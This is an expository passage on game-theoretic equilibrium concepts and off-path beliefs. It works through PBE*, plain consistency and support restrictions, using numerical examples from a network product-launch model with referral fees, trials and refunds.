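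Bonanno's condition is easy to meet in the price game. One plausibility ranking that meets it puts both types asking x* at the top, L asking any other price below that, and H asking any other price at the bottom. After any unexpected price, the most plausible explanation is that the seller is type L, so the buyer assigns probability zero to H.

Bonanno's *Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (2016) includes a game in which players assign a past move zero probability after one surprise and probability one half after a second. Bonanno's definition of PBE permits this change in beliefs, but sequential equilibrium does not. The difference matters when buyers can learn after a deviation.

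### Are surprises independent of one another?

Bonanno's ranking allows one player's deviation to change beliefs about what another player did. Watson wants a rule that limits such changes and is still easy to use. Watson argues that economists rarely use sequential equilibrium in applied work because finding suitable trembles is laborious, they sometimes want to allow a wider range of beliefs, and many of their games are infinite.

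Watson's rule, plain consistency, applies when a player believes two parts of the play are independent and then learns something about each separately. The player must update beliefs about each part separately, using Bayes' rule wherever it is defined, even if the player had given the news about the other part probability zero. The rule restricts only how a player's beliefs change from one of that player's turns to the next. Watson also states it for infinite games.

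In one of Watson's examples, player 2 chooses c, d or e with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, without seeing what player 1 has done. Player 3 then learns that player 1 has deviated and that player 2 did not choose c. Plain consistency requires player 3 to treat player 2's choice as independent of the deviation, and so to assign d a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or one quarter. Bonanno's definition permits other values.

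Merotto and Wolitzky, by contrast, think players may have good reason to treat two deviations as related. Perhaps the other players talked to each other or were hit by the same shock, and the model left this out. In their example, three firms decide whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of firms that invest minus 1.5, and a firm that doesn't invest earns nothing. In equilibrium all three invest. Firm C sees B's decision before making its own, but not A's.

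Suppose B unexpectedly fails to invest. C then earns 0.5 by investing if A has invested, and loses 0.5 if A has not. In a sequential equilibrium, trembles at different points are independent, so C remains sure that A invested and therefore invests. Plain consistency gives the same result. Merotto and Wolitzky's definition also allows C to suspect that whatever stopped B stopped A too, in which case C doesn't invest.

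They ask only that beliefs fit a common conditional probability system. This is a list of probabilities μ(A | B), one for every pair of events A and B, including events B that have zero probability at the start. The probabilities must obey the chain rule: if A is part of B and B is part of C, then

μ(A | C) = μ(A | B) · μ(B | C)

Beliefs must also agree with the equilibrium strategies wherever a player starts from a history that has positive probability given what that player knows. This rules out the coin-toss beliefs, because D's probabilities after heads and after tails must both come from the same estimate of who deviated. Plain consistency does not rule out similar beliefs in another coin-toss game, so neither definition is stricter than the other in every game.

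A full conditional probability system is unwieldy, and their main theorem replaces it with two numbers for each point in the game. The first is a rank, which measures how strongly players disbelieve that play will reach that point, and the second is a probability among points of the same rank. A point with rank r and probability q gets the weight q·eʳ, and beliefs are the limits of the relative weights as e goes to zero. In the price game, giving "L asks 5" a rank of 1 and "H asks 5" a rank of 2 produces the zero belief in H. These ranks are the powers of e in the tremble derivation.

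### Whether all buyers must agree

Suppose several buyers see the same unexpected price x, and none has private evidence about quality. In a sequential equilibrium, each buyer's belief is the limit of what Bayes' rule gives as the trembles shrink to zero. The definition uses one sequence of trembles for the whole game, so all buyers assign the same probabilities to H and L asking x by mistake and therefore reach the same belief, whether it is zero or something else.

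Weak PBE does not require buyers to share the same belief after a deviation, and disagreement among them would weaken the threat behind a pooling price. Suppose the seller in the example sets one price for two buyers, who each want one unit. After an unexpected price, one buyer holds the zero belief and the other keeps the prior. A seller who asks just under 7 then sells one unit. H would earn about 5 from that sale and earns 2(x* − 2) from selling two units at the pooling price x*, so H stays only if x* is at least 4.50. L would earn about 7 from the single sale, less than the 8 from selling two units at 4, so L stays at any pooling price from 4 upwards. H's incentive to deviate therefore raises the lowest pooling price from 4 to 4.50.

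Manea reports that a common objection to shared beliefs is to ask why different people should have the same theory about something that was not supposed to happen. The usual reply is that equilibrium analysis already assumes players agree about each other's strategies, so assuming they agree about deviations is in the same spirit. The newer definitions differ on this. Bonanno's plausibility ranking is common to all players, while plain consistency lets two players respond differently even to the same information. Merotto and Wolitzky assume a common system, mostly for simplicity, but also give a version in which each player has a separate one. A modeller can also assume the common belief outright, as Leduc, Jackson and Johari do in PBE*.

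## PBE* in the model of Leduc, Jackson and Johari

Leduc and colleagues devised PBE* for a seller who launches a new product among people who learn from their friends. Some consumers buy at once and learn the product's quality, while others wait to hear from them. The seller can influence who buys first through prices and referral rewards, such as the $1,000 that Tesla offered in 2015 to owners whose friends also bought a car. Since the seller already knows the product's quality, consumers may also treat the offer as a signal of it. The final version of the paper appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2017.

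### Two periods on a network

Each consumer in the model has some number of neighbours in a network, meaning people whose experience with the product they hear about. Consumers know how many neighbours they have, a number called their degree, but not how many neighbours those people have. They also know how common each degree is. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance makes the quality high with probability p and low otherwise.
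2. The seller sees the quality and announces a policy (P₀, P₁, η), which consists of a first-period price, a second-period price and a referral fee.
3. Consumers see the policy, and each one either buys at P₀ or waits.
4. Anyone with at least one neighbour who bought early learns the true quality.
5. Those who waited decide whether to buy at P₁. Early buyers pay nothing more. They keep using a good product and drop a bad one, and they collect η for each neighbour who buys in the second period.

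A good product is worth A₀ᴴ to a consumer in the first period and A₁ᴴ in the second, both positive. A bad one is worth A₀ᴸ and A₁ᴸ, both negative. If X is the number of a consumer's neighbours who buy in the second period, the payoffs are:

| Consumer's choice | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Buy early | A₀ᴴ + A₁ᴴ + ηX − P₀ | A₀ᴸ + ηX − P₀ |
| Wait, then buy | A₁ᴴ − P₁ | A₁ᴸ − P₁ |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |

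The first price can be negative, as when a firm pays a celebrity to use its product. The second price and the fee cannot be negative, and the seller cannot promise refunds.

In their numerical examples, Leduc and colleagues set the value of a good product at 10 in the first period and 20 in the second, the value of a bad one at −10 and −20, and p at 0.4. These numbers satisfy the model's two assumptions, one of which is that a consumer who has learned nothing does not want the product in the second period, even for free. Its expected value to that consumer is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 20 = −4. Second-period sales therefore depend entirely on early buyers, because only their neighbours learn that the product is good.

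The other assumption is that the first period of use, taken alone, is a bad bet. It is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 here. Buying early can still be worthwhile because the buyer can keep a good product and drop a bad one. Before any payment, its expected value is

Ā = 0.4 × (10 + 20) + 0.6 × (−10) = 6

A consumer certain to learn the quality from a neighbour could expect 0.4 × 20 = 8 by waiting, again before any payment. Consumers would therefore rather wait and let their neighbours take the risk.

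### Buying early or waiting

Whether it pays to wait depends on what the neighbours will do, which depends on what their neighbours will do, and so on through the network. Leduc and colleagues cut this chain short with a mean-field approximation. Each consumer assumes that every neighbour buys early with the same probability α, independently of the others. Someone with d neighbours then learns the quality with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵈ, and that person's gain from buying early instead of waiting is

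Ā − P₀ + ηp(1 − α)d − p[1 − (1 − α)ᵈ](A₁ᴴ − P₁)

as long as P₁ is no higher than A₁ᴴ. The first two terms are the value of buying early, less the price. The third is the expected income from referrals, since each neighbour waits with probability 1 − α and then buys only if the product is good. The last term is what the consumer could expect from waiting.

In a mean-field equilibrium, consumers respond optimally to α, and their choices produce that same α. The average gives more weight to people with many neighbours, because someone with twelve friends is a neighbour to twelve people. If f(d) is the share of consumers with d neighbours and μ(d) is the probability that they buy early, then

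α = Σ f(d)·d·μ(d) / Σ f(d)·d

Suppose that 37.5% of consumers have one neighbour, 52.5% have three and 10% have twelve. The seller charges 4 in the first period and 10 in the second, and pays a referral fee of 1. With the paper's values and α at one half, the comparison is:

| Neighbours | Value of buying early, less the price | Expected referral fees | Expected gain from waiting | Advantage of buying early |
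|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.5 | −0.9 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Consumers with one or twelve neighbours buy early, and those with three wait. Early buyers make up 47.5% of the population but exactly half when consumers are weighted by their number of neighbours, so α is correct and this is an equilibrium.

Leduc and colleagues prove that every mean-field equilibrium has this shape, although the group at either end may be empty. Expected referral income rises in proportion to the number of neighbours, while the benefit of waiting levels off once a consumer is almost sure to learn the quality. Without a referral fee, only people with few neighbours buy early, because they are least likely to learn the quality from others.

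### What each type of seller earns

Leduc and colleagues set the cost of production at zero. Profit per consumer is then

- for H: βP₀ + γP₁ − φη
- for L: βP₀

Here β is the share of consumers who buy early, γ is the share who wait, learn that the product is good and buy, and φ is the number of referral fees per consumer:

β = Σ f(d)·μ(d)

γ = Σ f(d)·(1 − μ(d))·[1 − (1 − α)ᵈ]

φ = (1 − α)·Σ f(d)·μ(d)·d

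L earns money only in the first period, because consumers who wait either learn that the product is bad or learn nothing, and don't buy in either case. For the same reason, L never pays a referral fee. In the example with three kinds of consumers, β is 0.475, γ is about 0.46 and φ is about 0.79. H therefore earns about 5.71 per consumer, most of it from late sales, and L earns 1.90.

### The definition of PBE*

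So far consumers have kept the prior p whatever the seller announces. Once they treat the policy as a signal, their posterior takes the place of p in the comparison between buying early and waiting. A PBE* specifies

- a strategy for the seller, giving a policy for each type;
- a belief about quality, shared by all consumers, after every possible policy;
- a mean-field equilibrium among consumers after every possible policy, given that belief.

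These must meet two conditions:

1. consumers' beliefs follow Bayes' rule after every policy that the seller's strategy uses;
2. the seller's strategy is a best response to the mean-field equilibria that follow the different policies.

Leduc and colleagues call PBE* a variation on perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They cite a 2016 manuscript by Watson for the underlying concept, which was an earlier stage of the work on plain consistency.

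The shared belief is the less unusual of the two additions. Merotto and Wolitzky call it standard to draw all players' beliefs from one system. PBE* lets consumers' off-path beliefs put any probability from 0 to 1 on high quality, provided they all hold the same belief.

Mean-field play changes the game more. Consumers respond to an average, whereas ordinary PBE would require each of them to respond to the actual strategies of particular neighbours. This can remove equilibria that exist in the exact game. Leduc and colleagues give the example of a star network, in which one person in the centre is linked to everyone else and there are no other links. If the seller uses two prices and no referral fee, the exact game has an equilibrium where only the person in the centre buys early, and another where only the people on the edge do. In the closest mean-field version, the people on the edge buy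 early. PBE* is therefore more than a refinement of PBE, because its consumers also reason in a simpler way.

### Proposition 5 and its proof

Leduc and colleagues show in their Proposition 5 that if a policy gives both types nonnegative profit when consumers keep their prior, there is a pooling PBE* in which both types choose that policy. They also show that no separating PBE* gives either type a positive profit.

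The first part uses the zero belief as the one-price example does. After the common policy, consumers play a mean-field equilibrium based on their prior. After any other policy, they buy nothing, so neither type can gain by deviating from a policy that earns at least zero.

Nonnegative profit is also necessary. A seller can earn zero by setting both prices so high that nobody would buy whatever their beliefs, for instance at 100 with the paper's values. A type that expected a loss from the common policy would do this instead. So both types can pool on a policy if and only if neither expects a loss from it.

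To prove the second part, suppose that the two types choose different policies and H earns a positive profit. L's policy then reveals low quality, so nobody buys from L at a nonnegative price and L earns at most zero. H's first price must be positive. If it were zero or less, all consumers would buy in the first period, knowing that they would get two periods of high quality for nothing, and H would have no one left to charge in the second. But if some consumers pay a positive first price, L can copy H's policy and collect the same first-period revenue. L prefers this to earning zero, so the types do not separate.

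The proposition also holds for a policy under which nobody buys early but everyone buys late, a case the written proof omits. H might favour such a policy because consumers who inferred high quality from it would not need a neighbour to tell them. H could charge 100 in the first period and 20 in the second, and sell to everyone at 20. But L could copy this policy, and there would be no early buyers to warn the others.

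H cannot separate by paying people to try the product. Only H could recover the money from late sales, but if the policy convinced consumers that quality was high, they would have no reason to wait and would all take the payment, leaving no late sales. In Spence's model, productive workers can separate because schooling costs them less, but here L can copy any first price, and the referral fees attached to it cost L nothing.

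### One neighbour each

Suppose that every consumer has exactly one neighbour, so the network consists of pairs of friends. With the paper's values, buying early is worth 6 before payment, and a product that someone knows to be good is worth 20 in the second period. Let the seller charge exactly these amounts and pay no referral fee, so the policy is (6, 20, 0). If a share a of consumers buys early, a consumer who waits has an early-buying friend with probability a, and the share who buy late from H is a(1 − a). Profits are

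- for H: 6a + 20a(1 − a)
- for L: 6a

| Share buying early, a | H's profit | L's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.65 | 8.45 | 3.90 |
| 0.80 | 8.00 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

H does best when 65% of consumers buy early. If fewer do, too many of the others never learn that the product is good. If more do, H gives up too many sales at 20. L has no late sales to protect, so it would like everyone to buy early.

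Leduc and colleagues prove that H cannot do better than 8.45 with any other policy on this network. When all consumers have the same number of neighbours, a two-price policy beats any policy that relies on referral fees. Consumers discount the fee because they will receive it only if the product is good, and they think the chance of that is 40%. H knows that the product is good and expects to pay the fee. Giving a consumer $1 of expected fees therefore costs H $2.50, while a $1 price cut costs $1.

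The figure of 8.45 also depends on mean-field play. In the exact game, friends could settle on an equilibrium in which one member of each pair buys early and the other always waits. Half the consumers would then buy early and half would buy late from H, who would earn 6 × ½ + 20 × ½ = 13. L would earn 3. In the mean-field version, who buys early is random, so in some pairs both friends buy early and in others both wait.

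### When consumers are indifferent

The prices of 6 and 20 leave consumers with no surplus. Buying early gives an expected payoff of 6 − 6 = 0, and waiting gives 20 − 20 = 0 to anyone who learns that the product is good and 0 to the rest. Consumers are therefore indifferent between buying early and waiting, whatever their friends do, so every row of the table is a mean-field equilibrium under the same policy.

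Leduc and colleagues reject letting the seller pick the most favourable of these as unlikely in practice, because it relies on every consumer being perfectly indifferent. They instead define profit as a limit of what the seller earns at slightly lower prices, where consumers have a preference.

Suppose the seller charges 5.74 and 19. Buying early now leaves a consumer with an expected 0.26. Waiting leaves 1 if the friend buys early and the product is good, so it is worth 0.4 × a × 1. The two are equal when a is 0.65. If fewer people bought early, waiting would be worth less than 0.26 and everyone would want to buy early. If more did, everyone would want to wait. The share must therefore be 0.65, and it stays there if the seller raises both prices in the right proportion:

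| First price | Second price | Share buying early | H's profit | L's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.74 | 19.00 | 0.65 | 8.05 | 3.73 |
| 5.974 | 19.90 | 0.65 | 8.41 | 3.88 |
| 5.9974 | 19.99 | 0.65 | 8.45 | 3.90 |

Other paths to the same prices give different results. If the seller takes the same small amount off both prices, everyone buys early and H's profit approaches 6. If the discount on the first price is tiny compared with the discount on the second, almost everyone waits and profit approaches zero. To get a share a of buyers to buy early, the seller must take 0.4a dollars off the first price for every dollar off the second. Leduc and colleagues define the profit from the policy as the highest limit the seller can reach this way.

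So H still gets the most favourable split of consumers, but can now achieve it with small discounts. In a pooling equilibrium, both types must use the same limit because consumers cannot tell them apart. H therefore cannot earn 8.45 while L earns 6, since those profits require different shares of early buyers.

### Policies that both types can share

At other policies the two profits can be far apart, mainly because only H pays referral fees. These are some examples with one neighbour each:

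| Policy (P₀, P₁, η) | Share buying early | H's profit | L's profit | Can both types pool on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 20, 0) | 0.65 | 8.45 | 3.90 | Yes |
| (4, 20, 0) | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | Yes |
| (7, 20, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, without any sales |
| (12, 20, 75) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9.60 | Yes |
| (20, 20, 70) | 0.50 | −2.50 | 10.00 | No, H would leave |
| (−1, 20, 0) | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | No, both would leave |

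At (12, 20, 75), consumers pay 6 more than early use is worth to them because they might receive a fee of 75. A consumer's friend waits with probability 0.2, and the product is good with probability 0.4, so the expected fee is 0.2 × 0.4 × 75 = 6. L collects 12 from four consumers in five and pays no fees. H collects the same amount from early buyers and also makes some late sales, but fees take nearly all of its revenue.

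L's formula also limits the first price. L earns βP₀, which is negative if the first price is negative and anyone accepts it. So in any pooling equilibrium where the product sells, on any network, the first price is at least zero, even though the model allows payments to early adopters.

### A check on negative first prices

According to the proof of Proposition 5, consumers who hold the zero belief do not adopt the product, whatever the policy. The following check is not in the paper. With the paper's values, a consumer who is sure the product is bad expects −10 − P₀ from buying early. Referral fees add nothing, because the consumer expects neighbours to learn that the product is bad. Waiting is worth zero, so the consumer refuses if P₀ is above −10, which agrees with the proof.

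The claim is false if P₀ is below −10. Suppose a seller pays consumers 12 each to take the product. Each expects to lose only 10 by using it, so they all accept in the first period. No one is left to buy in the second, and the seller loses 12 per consumer whatever the quality. Neither type would deviate to such a policy from one that earns at least zero.

At a price of exactly −10, consumers are indifferent. If only a quarter of them accepted, some of their friends would learn that H's product was good and pay 20 for it, and H would earn −10 × ¼ + 20 × ¼ × ¾ = 1.25. The paper's rule for ties excludes this result. At any price slightly below −10, everyone accepts, so in the limit the seller loses 10.

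The same argument applies on any network, with A₀ᴸ in place of −10, because the number of neighbours does not matter to someone who expects neither referrals nor useful news. The proof should therefore state that a deviation earns at most zero, instead of exactly zero, but this correction does not change Proposition 5.

### Referral fees when consumers are less pessimistic

The worst-belief lemma does not cover this model, because H can lose from consumers' optimism when the policy includes a large referral fee. Its conclusion still holds, because no deviation earns more than zero under the zero belief, and each type earns at least zero in any equilibrium. The zero belief therefore supports every pooling policy that any other belief supports.

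Less pessimistic beliefs do much worse here than in the one-price example, where passive beliefs still left the price of 7. Suppose that both types are meant to choose (6, 20, 0), with 65% of consumers buying early, and that consumers would keep their prior after any deviation. L could announce (100, 20, 470). If half of consumers buy early, someone who does so expects

6 − 100 + 0.4 × ½ × 470 = 0

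which is also the value of waiting, so this is a mean-field equilibrium. L collects 100 from half the consumers, or 50 per consumer, and never pays a fee because nobody buys late. That compares with 3.90 in the pool. H would lose 62.50 per consumer by making the same offer.

L can raise the first price and the fee together without limit, so passive beliefs cannot support any pooling policy in this model. Nor can any other fixed positive probability of high quality, even 1%, because L can always choose a fee large enough to make up for a low probability. If consumers must hold the same belief after every deviation, only a zero probability of high quality can support pooling.

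If beliefs can vary with the policy, consumers need to be very pessimistic only about offers with very large referral fees. After a deviation without a fee, consumers who put probability m on high quality would pay at most 40m − 10 to buy early. L stays in the pool as long as this is no more than 3.90, so m could be as high as about 35%. H would stay as well.

The result in this example also depends heavily on the requirement that consumers share one belief. Suppose that nine in ten consumers hold the zero belief after a deviation, and the other tenth keep the prior. L could announce (100, 20, 262). A consumer who keeps the prior expects 0.4 × 0.9 × 262, or about 94.3, in referral fees, which is just enough to make the offer worth accepting. L then earns 100 from a tenth of consumers, or 10 per consumer, and the pool at (6, 20, 0) breaks down. Referral fees let L profit far more from a few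 optimists than in the one-price example with two buyers, where one optimist raised the lowest pooling price only from 4 to 4.50.

### Choosing the best equilibrium for H

Proposition 5 allows a wide range of outcomes. With one neighbour each, the pooling equilibria include (7, 20, 0), where nothing sells, (6, 20, 0), where H earns more than twice as much as L, and (12, 20, 75), where L earns twelve times as much as H. Leduc and colleagues remark that no reasonable refinement selects among them, so they study the policy most profitable for H. Their later results on price discounts and referral fees all describe this policy.

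PBE* treats all the pooling equilibria alike, but there is an argument from outside PBE* for selecting the one H prefers. L earns nothing if consumers recognise it, so it has to copy whatever H does, which makes H's preferred policy the natural one for both to use. At (12, 20, 75), however, H follows a policy that suits L, and H doesn't deviate because consumers would take any other offer as proof of a bad product.

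The choice also affects the prediction. At (6, 20, 0), with 65% of consumers buying early, the seller's expected profit before learning the quality is

0.4 × 8.45 + 0.6 × 3.90 = 5.72

A seller who could commit to a policy before learning the quality would want more people to buy early, because late sales happen only if the product turns out to be good. If a fraction a of people buy early, the expected profit would be 6a + 8a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of about 6.13 at a = 87.5%.

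In an extension, Leduc and colleagues consider a monopolist who knows no more than consumers do. Discounts and referral fees then earn the same profit if everyone has the same number of neighbours. The seller and consumers agree on how likely the fee is to be paid, so fees that consumers expect to be worth a dollar cost the seller a dollar in expectation.

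## When buyers can learn after a deviation

In Leduc and colleagues' pooling equilibrium, consumers who see an unexpected policy buy nothing, so nobody finds out whether the product really is bad. The threat of losing all sales is weaker if a seller who deviates can still get a few consumers to try the product, because consumers may then discover that its quality is high.

### Why evidence cannot move a belief of zero

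The effect of evidence is easiest to follow in terms of odds. If a consumer puts probability m on high quality, the odds of high quality are m/(1 − m). Bayes' rule then becomes

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if H) / (chance of the evidence if L)

Suppose independent testers report on the product and each is right nine times in ten, whatever the quality. A good report is nine times as likely for a good product as for a bad one, so each good report multiplies the odds that the product is good by 9.

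| Starting belief in high quality | After 1 good report | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 85.7% | 98.2% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 45.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 86.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero belief and a very small one lead to much the same decisions if no news is coming, but they can lead to opposite decisions if consumers can learn. A consumer who initially puts the probability of high quality at one in a thousand is fairly confident of it after four good reports, but one who starts at exactly zero attributes every good report to a tester's error, however many arrive.

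Now suppose the consumer sees something that only a good product could do. This evidence has a probability of 1 if quality is high and 0 if it is low, and for a consumer with a zero belief Bayes' rule gives

0 × 1 / (0 × 1 + 1 × 0) = 0/0

This is the same undefined expression that arose after the unexpected policy. The consumer had assigned zero probability first to the policy and then to the discovery of high quality.

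Battigalli and Bonanno (1997) describe a principle that covers both kinds of evidence. Someone who regards a state as impossible should continue to do so unless new information excludes every state that person had thought possible. A consumer who is certain that quality is low should therefore still assign zero probability to high quality after a good report from a fallible tester, since the report does not exclude low quality. If the consumer instead sees proof of high quality, they have to form a new belief.

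The earlier trembles, with probability e for L and e² for H, give the same answer. While e is positive, Bayes' rule determines a single set of beliefs, as the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains. After n good reports, the odds of high quality are

e × p/(1 − p) × 9ⁿ

For any fixed n, this goes to zero as e goes to zero. But after proof of high quality, the posterior is 1 for every positive e, so its limit is also 1.

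In the first of these limits, the belief stays at zero after any number of reports only because the modeller fixes that number first and then makes mistakes as rare as necessary. The belief is fragile when mistakes are rare but still possible. If p is 0.4 and e is 0.001, four good reports raise the probability of high quality to 81%.

### What a neighbour's trial reveals

Leduc and colleagues avoid these difficulties by assuming that a neighbour's trial always gives conclusive evidence of quality. Even weak PBE requires a consumer who receives such evidence of high quality to believe it, because a player can give weight only to histories that fit what she has observed. With the paper's values, she will pay up to 20 for the product in the second period, whatever she believed when she saw the policy.

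If neighbours passed on only fallible impressions, a zero belief would be permanent, and no amount of praise from them could persuade a consumer to buy from a seller who had announced the wrong policy.

Suppose that, after a deviation, a consumer learns that a friend has bought the product by mistake but hasn't yet heard whether it works. The purchase is a second surprise, but unlike news of how the product turned out, it carries no information about quality, because the friend knew no more than the consumer did. In a sequential equilibrium the consumer therefore still assigns zero probability to high quality, while weak PBE would allow that probability to jump to one half.

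Sellers can sometimes supply conclusive evidence themselves. In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), a sender chooses which verifiable results to show. After an unexpected message, the receiver holds the worst belief for the sender that is consistent with the results shown. Requiring this belief does not change the set of equilibrium outcomes, for much the same reason as in the worst-belief lemma. In the one-price example, if H could show a certificate that only good units can get, the buyer would have to believe that quality is high. H could then charge almost 10 and earn almost 8. Since H earns at most 5 in any pool, every pooling equilibrium would fail. If H could show only a good result that bad units sometimes get too, the buyer could still assign zero probability to high quality.

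### Paying a few consumers to try the product

If consumers assign zero probability to the product being good, a seller can create evidence by paying some of them to use it. But Leduc and colleagues' policies set the same first-period price for everyone, so a large enough payment attracts all consumers and leaves nobody to buy later.

Suppose instead that the seller can limit the offer to a randomly chosen share a of consumers. The paper doesn't include this policy or the calculation that follows. With the paper's values, a consumer who is sure that the product is bad expects to lose 10 by using it, so a payment of 10, plus a penny to break the tie, is enough to get them to try it. Consumers who don't get the offer buy at just under 20 in the second period, after hearing from a neighbour that the product is good.

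If everyone has one neighbour, a consumer outside the trial learns the quality with probability a. H's profit per consumer is then

−10a + 20a(1 − a)

This is highest when a is one quarter, where it equals 1.25. With d neighbours each, the chance of hearing from at least one trial user is 1 − (1 − a)ᵈ, and the profit becomes

−10a + 20(1 − a)[1 − (1 − a)ᵈ]

| Neighbours each | Best share to pay | H's profit from limited trials | H's profit in its best pooling equilibrium |
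|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.25 | 8.45 |
| 3 | 28% | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 18% | 12.3 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 7% | 17.4 | 18.6 |

H can therefore recover most of its profit in a well-connected network, even if every consumer starts certain that the product is bad. When each consumer has ten neighbours, H pays about 1.8 per consumer for trials and makes about 14.2 from late sales.

H earns at least the profits from trials whatever consumers believe, not only under the zero belief. A more optimistic consumer is even happier to be paid for using the product, and waiting is worth almost nothing because the second price is close to the product's full value. Some consumers who hear no news might also buy, which would add to H's profit.

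Limited trials therefore rule out any pooling equilibrium in which H earns less than this floor. With one neighbour each, they rule out (7, 20, 0), where nothing sells, and (12, 20, 75), where fees leave H with 0.80. The policy (4, 20, 0), under which everyone buys early and H earns 4, survives with one neighbour but not with ten.

H's best pooling equilibrium survives in every row of the table. For any share of early users, H makes the same late sales in the pool as in a trial, but each early user pays H 6 in the pool and costs it 10 in a trial. L never wants to run a trial, because it would pay for the users and make no late sales.

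Trials work better if the seller can choose who takes part. In the earlier example with three kinds of consumers, 10% had twelve neighbours, and H earned about 5.7 from the pooling policy. H would earn at most 4.9 from a trial with randomly chosen users, so it would stay in the pool. Paying only the consumers with twelve neighbours costs 1 per consumer, and 54% of all consumers then learn that the product is good and buy it late. H earns about 9.9, so it leaves the pool. A seller who cannot see the network could do this only if popular people were easy to recognise.

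H may not have to pay if a few consumers ignore the threat or make mistakes. If 2% of consumers take the product for free after a deviation, H earns about 3.6 per consumer from late sales when everyone has ten neighbours, and about 12.5 when everyone has fifty. The threat therefore works only if almost nobody tries the product, and fewer exceptions are enough to undermine it when consumers have more neighbours.

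### Refunds

A seller can also take over the risk of low quality by promising a refund. Leduc and colleagues work out such a policy before excluding it from their model. With their numbers, the seller charges 30 in the first period and pays back 40 if quality turns out to be low. The buyer's payoff is then

- if quality is high: 10 + 20 − 30 = 0
- if quality is low: −10 − 30 + 40 = 0

The buyer breaks even whether the product is good or bad, so her belief about quality doesn't affect her willingness to buy. If the price were slightly lower, she would strictly prefer to buy, regardless of her belief.

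By offering the refund, H collects 30 from every consumer and never has to pay a refund. In any pooling equilibrium, H gets at most 6 from an early buyer, after referral fees, and at most 20 from a late one. H would therefore deviate from every pooling equilibrium to offer the refund. L wouldn't make the same offer, because it would lose 10 per consumer.

Leduc and colleagues reply that consumers cannot rely on the promise, because a firm with a bad product could close and keep the money. A buyer with a zero belief expects to be dealing with such a firm. If it won't pay, she expects to lose 40 by accepting, so she refuses, and the zero belief works as a threat again.

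This reply is convincing for a new firm with one product and few assets. It is less convincing if the firm has other business to protect, or if a bank holds the 40 until the quality is known. But the bank would need some way to check the quality, because a buyer who has used a good product for one period can expect another 20 from keeping it, and would complain falsely if a complaint alone got her 40.

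A refund of no more than 20 for anyone who returns the product avoids this problem. To attract a buyer with a zero belief, the refund also has to exceed the price by 10, because she expects to lose 10 by using the product. She would refuse an ordinary money-back guarantee, which returns only the price, because it would leave her 10 worse off. A price of 10 with a refund of 20 meets both conditions, and H then earns 10 from every consumer. This is more than its best pooling profit when each consumer has one neighbour (8.45) but less than when each has ten (15.7).

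Limited trials do not depend on such a promise because the seller pays the users at the start, so Leduc and colleagues' objection to refunds does not apply to trials. A trial requires enough cash to pay the first users and a way to limit their number.

### Whether a convinced player may change her mind

In the cases so far, the second surprise came from the product. In longer games it can also come from the seller, who may act again after buyers have become certain. Many models with hidden information restrict what buyers can then believe. One such rule, which Osborne and Rubinstein named "never dissuaded once convinced" in 1990, requires a player who gives a type probability zero to keep doing so for the rest of the game, on and off the equilibrium path. Economists also call this a support restriction, because the support of a belief is the set of types to which it gives positive probability,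 and the rule prevents that set from growing.

Starkov (2020), in *Only Time Will Tell*, defends the rule by arguing that players gather more evidence over time and never forget it. Osborne and Rubinstein argued that a player who has become certain of the other player's type should not be allowed to begin doubting it, because nobody allows such doubt in games where everyone knows the other player's type from the start.

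Starkov also uses a stricter version, in which an unexpected action makes the receiver certain that the sender is the lowest type not yet ruled out. With two types, this is the zero belief, and the rule makes it permanent. If senders always benefit from a better reputation, this version allows the same equilibrium payoffs and on-path behaviour as the original rule. Starkov assumes that public news never fully reveals the sender's type, so no one in that model has to keep a belief that the evidence has disproved. A neighbour's trial in Leduc and colleagues' model does reveal the type, so the rule would need Battigalli and Bonanno's exception there.

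The evidence-based defence of the rule is weakest immediately after a deviation. An unexpected price doesn't prove that quality is low, because a good seller could have asked the same price. The modeller chooses to interpret the surprise as leaving zero probability that the seller is good. If the seller then does something a bad seller would have no reason to do, the buyer has good reason to reconsider that interpretation, but the rule forbids it.

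The rule can also leave a game without any equilibrium. In *Support restrictions and sequential equilibria*, Madrigal, Tan and Werlang (1987) use an example to explain why this often happens, and find that such restrictions may exclude very salient equilibria. A variation on the one-price example, not taken from their paper, shows how both problems can occur.

Suppose a dealer pays 5 for any unit, good or bad. Sellers can go to the dealer or to a market, where competing buyers pay what they expect a unit to be worth. Good units have a certificate, which their sellers can show or hide. In the natural outcome, H goes to the market, shows the certificate and gets 10, while L goes to the dealer and gets 5. If L went to the market without a certificate, buyers would recognise the unit as bad and pay 4.

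The rule excludes this outcome. If only H goes to the market, buyers there are certain of high quality before they look for a certificate. Under the rule they must remain certain even when a seller has no certificate, so they still pay 10. L would then prefer the market to the dealer.

L cannot go to the market in equilibrium either. If L went there even occasionally, buyers would have some doubt about quality, and H would show the certificate to get the full price. Buyers would then know that a seller without a certificate was L and pay 4, so L would prefer the dealer. Since H always does best in the market, no equilibrium satisfies the rule.

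In *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs*, Nöldeke and van Damme (1990) study signalling games in which the informed player acts repeatedly. They consider the restriction dubious in itself and argue that it generally produces "too much" pooling. An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. In each of two periods, a seller can buy an advertisement, which costs a good seller 1 and a bad one 3. The seller earns an extra 2 in any period when buyers think that quality is high.

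If beliefs can change, good sellers can advertise in both periods and bad ones in neither. Buyers believe that any seller who doesn't advertise is bad, even one who advertised before. A bad seller who advertised once would pay 3 to gain 2, so copying good sellers isn't worthwhile.

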